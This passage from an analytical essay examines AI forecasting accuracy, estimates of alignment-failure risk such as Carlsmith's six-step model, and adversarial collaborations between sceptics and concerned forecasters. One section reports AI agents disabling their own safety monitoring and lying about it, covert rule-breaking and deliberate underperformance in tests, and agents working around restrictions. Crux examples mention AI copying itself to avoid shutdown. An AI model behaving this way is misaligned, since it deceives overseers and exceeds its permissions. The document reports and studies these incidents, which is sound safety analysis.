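Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.69 on each and beaten both groups on all four.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. This may be partly because the experts did worse on some climate questions. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen. They seem to have expected faster technical progress in general, which made their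 AI forecasts more accurate at the expense of their climate forecasts.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

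Superforecasters had already been too cautious about AI progress in an earlier set of contests. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

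The tournament also has a question about AGI, which resolves in 2030 according to whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will say so, and the AI experts gave 9%, though Hadshar notes that only five of them answered. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters will score 4.6 and the experts 2.4. If he says no, both scores will be close to zero.

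### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers what would happen in AI by the end of the year, and 421 people replied. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
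|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
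| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the benchmark forecasts' apparent accuracy is due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below o3's score. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

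The revenue forecast started from an out-of-date figure. By the end of 2024, the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains less than half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

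LEAP's panel, which includes many senior researchers, did worse on some of the same measures. In August 2025 Todd, a member more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's volunteers had been almost exactly right about the end of 2025, so the faster progress was foreseeable.

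In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the section had only 15 problems, so the two forecasts differed by only about three problems.

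The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's forecasts are almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would give. A doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent trend, would have given about 6.4 hours.

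Revenue beat the forecasts again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

In most other respects, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse guide and led with the lower figure. By August, with more data, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%. At 80%, events that take a year in the scenario would take 15 months. This is a good result for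 a story that showed its authors' single most likely path and that many readers took for science fiction, though the authors did the grading themselves.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank, but according to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, which he calls "woefully off". A question with that deadline could still resolve "no" under LEAP's strict criteria, in which case a forecast of 7% would earn an excellent score.

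Todd scored a range of forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had predicted progress that was too slow, especially superforecasters and the public. He attributes part of his own error to misreading benchmarks. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

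### Misses in the other direction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and there is a shortage of them. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks the prediction as a miss for these reasons. But it grades only Hinton's claim about whether hospitals would still need radiologists, not his claim about how well machines would read scans.

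In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in 2025, with a handful of cars in one city. Forecasters still disagree about how fast such services will spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to have 7.3% of the ride-hailing market in 2027, while the superforecaster expected 2.2%.

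Other company leaders have also predicted advances too early. The ledger records misses for Musk (AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (AI writing 90% of code in 2025) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (AI agents joining the workforce in 2025). Todd judges them less harshly, and thinks that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. The two assessments are compatible, because a ledger of hits and misses counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

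AI researchers have predicted some milestones too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates forecast in a survey of AI researchers with what had happened by the time the article was published. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years earlier. But the researchers had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, and it had done neither.

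Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. This is consistent with the surprising revenue figures, because a rate of $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of the American economy. AI companies can therefore double their income without visibly changing national statistics.

### How much carries over to AGI

The misses are weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI, and weaker grounds for moving AGI dates closer, than their number suggests. If the tournament's four AI questions had been unrelated, a calibrated group with the experts' probabilities would have seen all four results happen about one time in 500, and one with the superforecasters' probabilities about one time in 32,000. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four. If the results always came together, the chances would be as high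 as one in 12 (8.6%) for the experts and one in 43 (2.3%) for the superforecasters. The true chances are somewhere in between. The later misses on FrontierMath, programming and time horizons may largely repeat one mistake, which was not expecting the faster progress since 2024 to continue.

People who look back at forecasts also choose which ones to score. AI Forecast Ledger scores "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme, and only one of the five it has settled came true. That one was the Olympiad gold medal, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Todd, who looked mostly at benchmarks, revenue and mathematics over an unusually fast 18 months, found forecasters too cautious. Even the tournament, whose organisers fixed the questions in advance, can so far be judged only on questions that resolve within three years.

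LEAP's date for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI comes this century, and past forecasting errors suggest conflicting corrections to it. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 nearly came true about a year after he made it, so progress was roughly five times as fast as he expected. Dividing the 24 years to 2050 by five gives 2031. Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists has already run to ten years and shows no sign of coming true soon. At least doubling the 24 years to match gives 2074 or later. Which correction makes more sense depends on whether AGI is more like a high score on a very broad test or more like replacing radiologists, and LEAP's definition has elements of both.

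Accuracy on short-range forecasts also doesn't show whose view of AGI to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about the risks of the coming century.

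## Estimating the chance that alignment succeeds

Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive can at least extend a trend, such as the growing length of the tasks AI completes, but alignment has no trend with an agreed end point. Developers measure how often their systems break rules in tests and can reduce that rate, but nobody knows how low it must be for a system much more capable than its makers to be safe. Forecasters also have no past cases from which to calculate a base rate, and no forecast of alignment success has yet been checked against an outcome. Even after AGI exists, people will be able to observe only that nothing has gone badly wrong so far.

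The chance that alignment succeeds also depends on how hard people work on it, and a forecast can change how hard they work. Suppose researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, alarmed governments fund much more safety work, and the chance falls to 10%. The 30% was an accurate estimate of the risk without the extra work, but it was too high as an estimate of the risk given how governments would respond. Survey organisers seldom specify which of these estimates they want.

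### What AI researchers answer

In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day and to divide 100% among outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent then received one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which differed in the cause or the deadline.

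| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about control comes closest to asking whether alignment will fail, but its answers are inconsistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the chance in the bottom row should be no higher than the chance in the top row. Yet the median is twice as high and the mean is three points higher, a larger gap than chance differences between the groups asked each question would usually produce. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A specific story about how something happens can seem likelier than the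 thing itself because the story is easier to imagine.

In the top row, the mean (16%) is about three times the median (5%) because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the average view. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The answers also barely changed when the forecast arrival dates moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the median chance of extinction from AI stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the question about HLMI's long-run effects, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. These answers provide no evidence that researchers believed having less time to prepare makes a catastrophe more likely.

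The low response rate matters more here than for arrival dates, because worry about AI could be a reason to reply. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how much this might matter in a comment on Grace's summary of the survey. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If these worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 20%, which is still a lot.

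Other surveys have produced higher figures by asking different people or asking about milder outcomes. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older poll, found that respondents gave about a one in three chance that HLMI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, and "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. *Existential risk from AI survey results* surveyed 44 people. According to one commenter, their answers were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates already published, and MIRI staff gave much higher figures than everyone else, as the commenter had predicted.

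The Forecasting Research Institute chose an event that would be easier to verify when it questioned LEAP's panel in May and June 2026. AI must directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for a world where AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
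|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Turning these into one overall forecast requires the probability of rapid progress, which LEAP's earlier question about the panel's votes failed to measure. LEAP's event also differs from the Expert Survey's. The Expert Survey would count AI taking permanent control of the world without killing many people, but not a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest in charge. LEAP would count the second but not the first. Some panellists gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one was large enough for LEAP to count, so their forecasts were as much about people's response to AI as about AI itself.

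Individual researchers have published much higher figures, often called their "p(doom)", for other events and deadlines. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as giving "maybe 20%" to misalignment ending normal life for his readers within a year. His estimate covers major wars as well as death, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

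Such conditions are easily lost when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly objects that Hubinger's number isn't based on data. But a few lines after quoting it, she describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which shortens his ten years to about four. Christiano gave no number in September. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he spoke of "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That avoids false precision, but readers have to guess whether he means 2% or 40%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, confidently expects humanity to still be here in 2030, but that outcome would hardly count against an estimate of 10%.

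### Percentages and odds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the answer format can greatly change people's estimates of risk. It asked college graduates from the general public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Bouchard points out that the first figure is 750,000 times the second.

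Both formats probably pushed people towards particular answers. People who think in whole percentages may feel that 1% is about as low as an answer can go, while a list of very rare events suggests that tiny numbers are normal. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which had the larger effect.

The lower figure is also hard to defend, so it may not be what people really think once they understand small numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million. Anyone who gives 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes must think that asteroids, wars, pandemics and AI together are much less dangerous than Ord thinks asteroids alone are.

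AI researchers may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers could be subject to some version of the effect, but note that they have quantitative training and that those who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures. One of LEAP's authors, replying to Bouchard, argued that the result is about the special difficulty of measuring low probabilities and doesn't discredit survey questions in general. That is fair for questions where most answers are near 50%, but many people give low answers about extinction from AI, and the recurring 5% may partly be a conventional way to write "unlikely, but not negligible".

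### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can also break the question into parts. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business or hacking. He estimated the chance that six things would all happen by 2070, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

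| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but are attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
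| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

So the result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Few people could confidently say that step 3 has a probability of 40% rather than 30% or 50%. Lowering every step by ten points gives an overall probability of 1.6%. Raising every step by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 13%. If Carlsmith's errors were equally likely to go either way at each step, many would cancel out, and the result would usually be between about 3% and 7%. But someone who is too relaxed or too worried about AI will make errors in the same direction at every step.

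Because the 5% accounts for the possibility that nobody can build AGI by 2070, it is also not the chance that alignment fails once AGI exists. If the first two steps happen, Carlsmith's remaining numbers give a 10% chance of catastrophe. If only the first is certain, they give 8%, so anyone who accepts his numbers but now expects AGI within a few years should already put the chance well above 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

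The Expert Survey gives some outside opinion on the fourth step. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Most respondents did expect systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals.

### Whether long chains mislead

Yudkowsky argues that estimates like this come out too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but 50% may have been too low for the later stages. A candidate who survives the first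 four stages is evidently stronger than most people thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

The steps towards an AI catastrophe are connected in a similar way. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard, in which case steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance, and a 60% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 10% chance. Seen from the start, each step has a probability of 42%, and multiplying those gives 7%. The real chance of all three is

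0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ ≈ 29%.

If step 3 happens, alignment is probably hard, and the remaining steps will probably follow. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) also warns about multiplying guesses whose uncertainties are linked.

Carlsmith knew this, so each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In the example, a forecaster who did that properly would answer 42%, 79% and 89%, and multiplying those gives the right result. Yudkowsky argues that people seldom imagine the later situation vividly enough to raise their numbers that much. Carlsmith's own figures for the three steps are 40%, 65% and 40%. The drop at the end is defensible, since taking power from all of humanity is far harder than causing a trillion dollars of damage, and the damage would have warned everyone. But someone who had not fully taken in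 what the first four steps imply would also lower the number there.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If six steps each have a 99% chance and a cautious forecaster writes 90% for all of them, the result is 53% when it should be 94%. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For instance, humanity could lose control gradually, without any episode that caused a trillion dollars of damage.

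Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made a similar complaint in his 2021 review of Carlsmith's report and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that success, rather than catastrophe, takes many steps. For example, researchers might have to find a method that works on systems much stronger than any they have tested, and find it in time. The leading developers would have to use it even when it slows them down, and so would their rivals and everyone who builds such systems later. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, which sounds generous, alignment succeeds 33% of the time.

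Yudkowsky's objections to long chains apply to this one too. The steps are correlated, because a developer careful enough to find a good method is probably careful enough to use it. Success also has other routes, such as alignment turning out to be easy. A long chain tends to make whatever outcome is at its end look unlikely, so it helps to build one chain for catastrophe and another for success. If a forecaster gets 5% for catastrophe and 33% for success, the total is 38% when it should be roughly 100%, so at least one of the chains is badly wrong.

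The best defence of Carlsmith's method is that its steps show where people disagree. Two people might both put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. One thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build the AI systems Carlsmith describes by then, but a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The other is sure that someone will build them and gives catastrophe a 5% chance. They seem to agree if they give only the overall figure, but if the systems arrive in 2030, the first person should move to 50% while the second stays at 5%.

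### Evidence from current systems

Experiments can test steps 3 and 4, which are about how AI systems behave, but may not settle them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the rate of such actions across the tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions.

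Optimists and pessimists can both accurately cite the same experiment. A fairly simple kind of training removed about 97% of the misbehaviour, but some remained, and part of the improvement may come from models recognising tests.

Misbehaviour outside tests has not settled the argument either. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A few days later the company described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The same month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and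 internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these nineteen incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many incidents nobody noticed. A rising count could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are using more of them, or that monitoring has improved.

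Optimists emphasise that the agents were mostly trying too hard to finish their assigned tasks, that the damage was small, and that the companies caught the problems and can train against them. They see the incidents as bugs of the kind engineers are used to fixing. Pessimists imagine the same behaviour in a system that can hide what it does. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its work is already acquiring access that nobody meant it to have, and an agent that lies about disabling its monitoring is more worrying.

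What has happened so far persuades few people because optimists and pessimists both roughly expected it. Suppose an optimist had given a 70% chance that by 2026 AI systems would occasionally break rules but do little damage, and a pessimist had given 80%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the pessimist by only 53% to 47%.

Forecasters disagree about whether results from today's systems carry over to stronger ones. There are decent reasons to think they do. Companies will probably build the next systems with similar methods and data, and fix many faults before they become dangerous. The main reason for doubt is that companies will have found and fixed those faults in systems too weak to defeat their overseers.

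### Planning for different levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) responds to this uncertainty by planning for three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and the social effects of AI. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it, and Anthropic would concentrate on that effort. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can reliably control an AI more capable than its makers. Anthropic says it would then gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn the world, so that institutions can prevent people from building dangerous systems.

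Splitting the question in this way shows where effort matters. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the point.

| Alignment is | Chance | Success with current effort | Success with much more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 99% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Very hard | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall | | 61% | 76% |

The whole gain comes from the intermediate row, and quoting only the 61% hides that. In the very hard case, more research of the same kind achieves nothing, and avoiding a catastrophe means not building the systems.

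The chances in the second column are as hard to estimate as any other number in this field. In the Expert Survey, 57% of respondents considered the alignment problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but that would be true in both the intermediate and the very hard case, so the result doesn't help us choose between them. Watching current systems may not help much either. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, so good behaviour today is compatible with both the top and bottom rows of the table. Mistaking the bottom row for the top one would be the most harmful error, and a company whose income comes from selling AI has a financial reason to make it.

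## Why informed forecasters stay apart, and questions that could separate them

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together the two sides of the debate about AI risk for months, and both times they finished almost as far apart as they started. Their disagreement is more troubling because hearing each other's arguments did so little to reduce it.

### Four months of paid argument

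In the institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the forecasts of benchmark scores and carbon capture, participants also estimated the chances of much larger events by 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives those for all causes.

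| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

(The first two rows show AI experts, and the others show experts from every field in the tournament.)

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. But participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Evidence about AI should have little effect on someone's estimate for nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differing views of how fragile the world is in general.

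Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. According to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior and all know one another's probabilities and that everyone is rational. But real forecasters start from different priors, and they may doubt that their opponents are being rational.

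Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is decent evidence that they had been talking mostly to people who agreed with them. The extreme long-term forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins with AI far stronger than today's would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

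Other people blamed the tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback on his notes, by which time he had forgotten the details. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

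Accuracy on the early questions was almost unrelated to views about 2100, perhaps because forecasters differed little in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The two sides also made many similar short-range forecasts. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2035. AI reached gold in 2025, earlier than both groups expected, so the result provided little evidence about which group to trust on extinction.

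### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, mainly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

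The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk.

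The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even that small change was mostly not due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%.

Each group could list most of the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. But a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out a concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because the sceptics' leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

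Small changes of mind are also fairly normal in this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scientists who had worked with their academic opponents, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants and organisers proposed roughly 250 cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

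The sceptics' low starting point explains a lot of this. Their median forecast was a 1% chance that METR would reach that conclusion, and if it did, their median forecast of catastrophe would rise only to 1%. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't, without contradicting herself, give more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher.

Several popular topics were even less useful. The median person in each group expected to learn nothing about the risk by finding out whether the American economy grows by 4% a year up to 2030 or whether the government requires companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

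Another question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and it already has on any ordinary reading of the question. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. But the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. So by their own forecasts, an achievement that both groups thought unlikely should hardly affect their disagreement.

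### Timing and the burden of proof

The two groups agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The groups disagreed about what would happen next, and how soon. The concerned group's median forecast for the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

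Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction, a halving of the population or misery for most people.

This question covers a longer period than the original one, but also more kinds of harm. The longer period probably explains much of the agreement, because the groups were still far apart on a somewhat milder disaster before 2100. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year span before then, and the concerned group gave 32%. People also risk little by agreeing on a thousand-year forecast, because nobody can check it.

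The groups also differed in how much proof they wanted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. They doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to rely on theory.

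People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the risk because they started from different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person see a test result that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If the sceptic started at 0.1%, they should move to 1%. If the concerned person started at 25%, they should move to 77%, because their odds rise from 1 to 3 to 10 to 3. Both have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

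Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relies on theory because it is predicting a break with history and so has no record to cite. Another replied that this may explain why the group uses theory but doesn't make its arguments more reliable. This commenter added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if good forecasters studied this one for weeks and didn't change their minds, that counts heavily against it.

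That is a fair point, but its weight depends on whether people who are good at forecasting elections and wars can recognise a sound argument about AI. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because the tournament's superforecasters expected the Olympiad medal ten years later than it came.

### Finding the questions worth asking

A conditional tree is a way to find evidence that would change a forecast. It starts with the forecast and branches according to what happens first, with a new probability on each branch. A separate project at the institute builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts.

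Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that, by 2030, evaluators will catch a leading AI system copying itself to avoid being shut down. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 24%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 4%. As they should, her two possible later forecasts average out to her present one:

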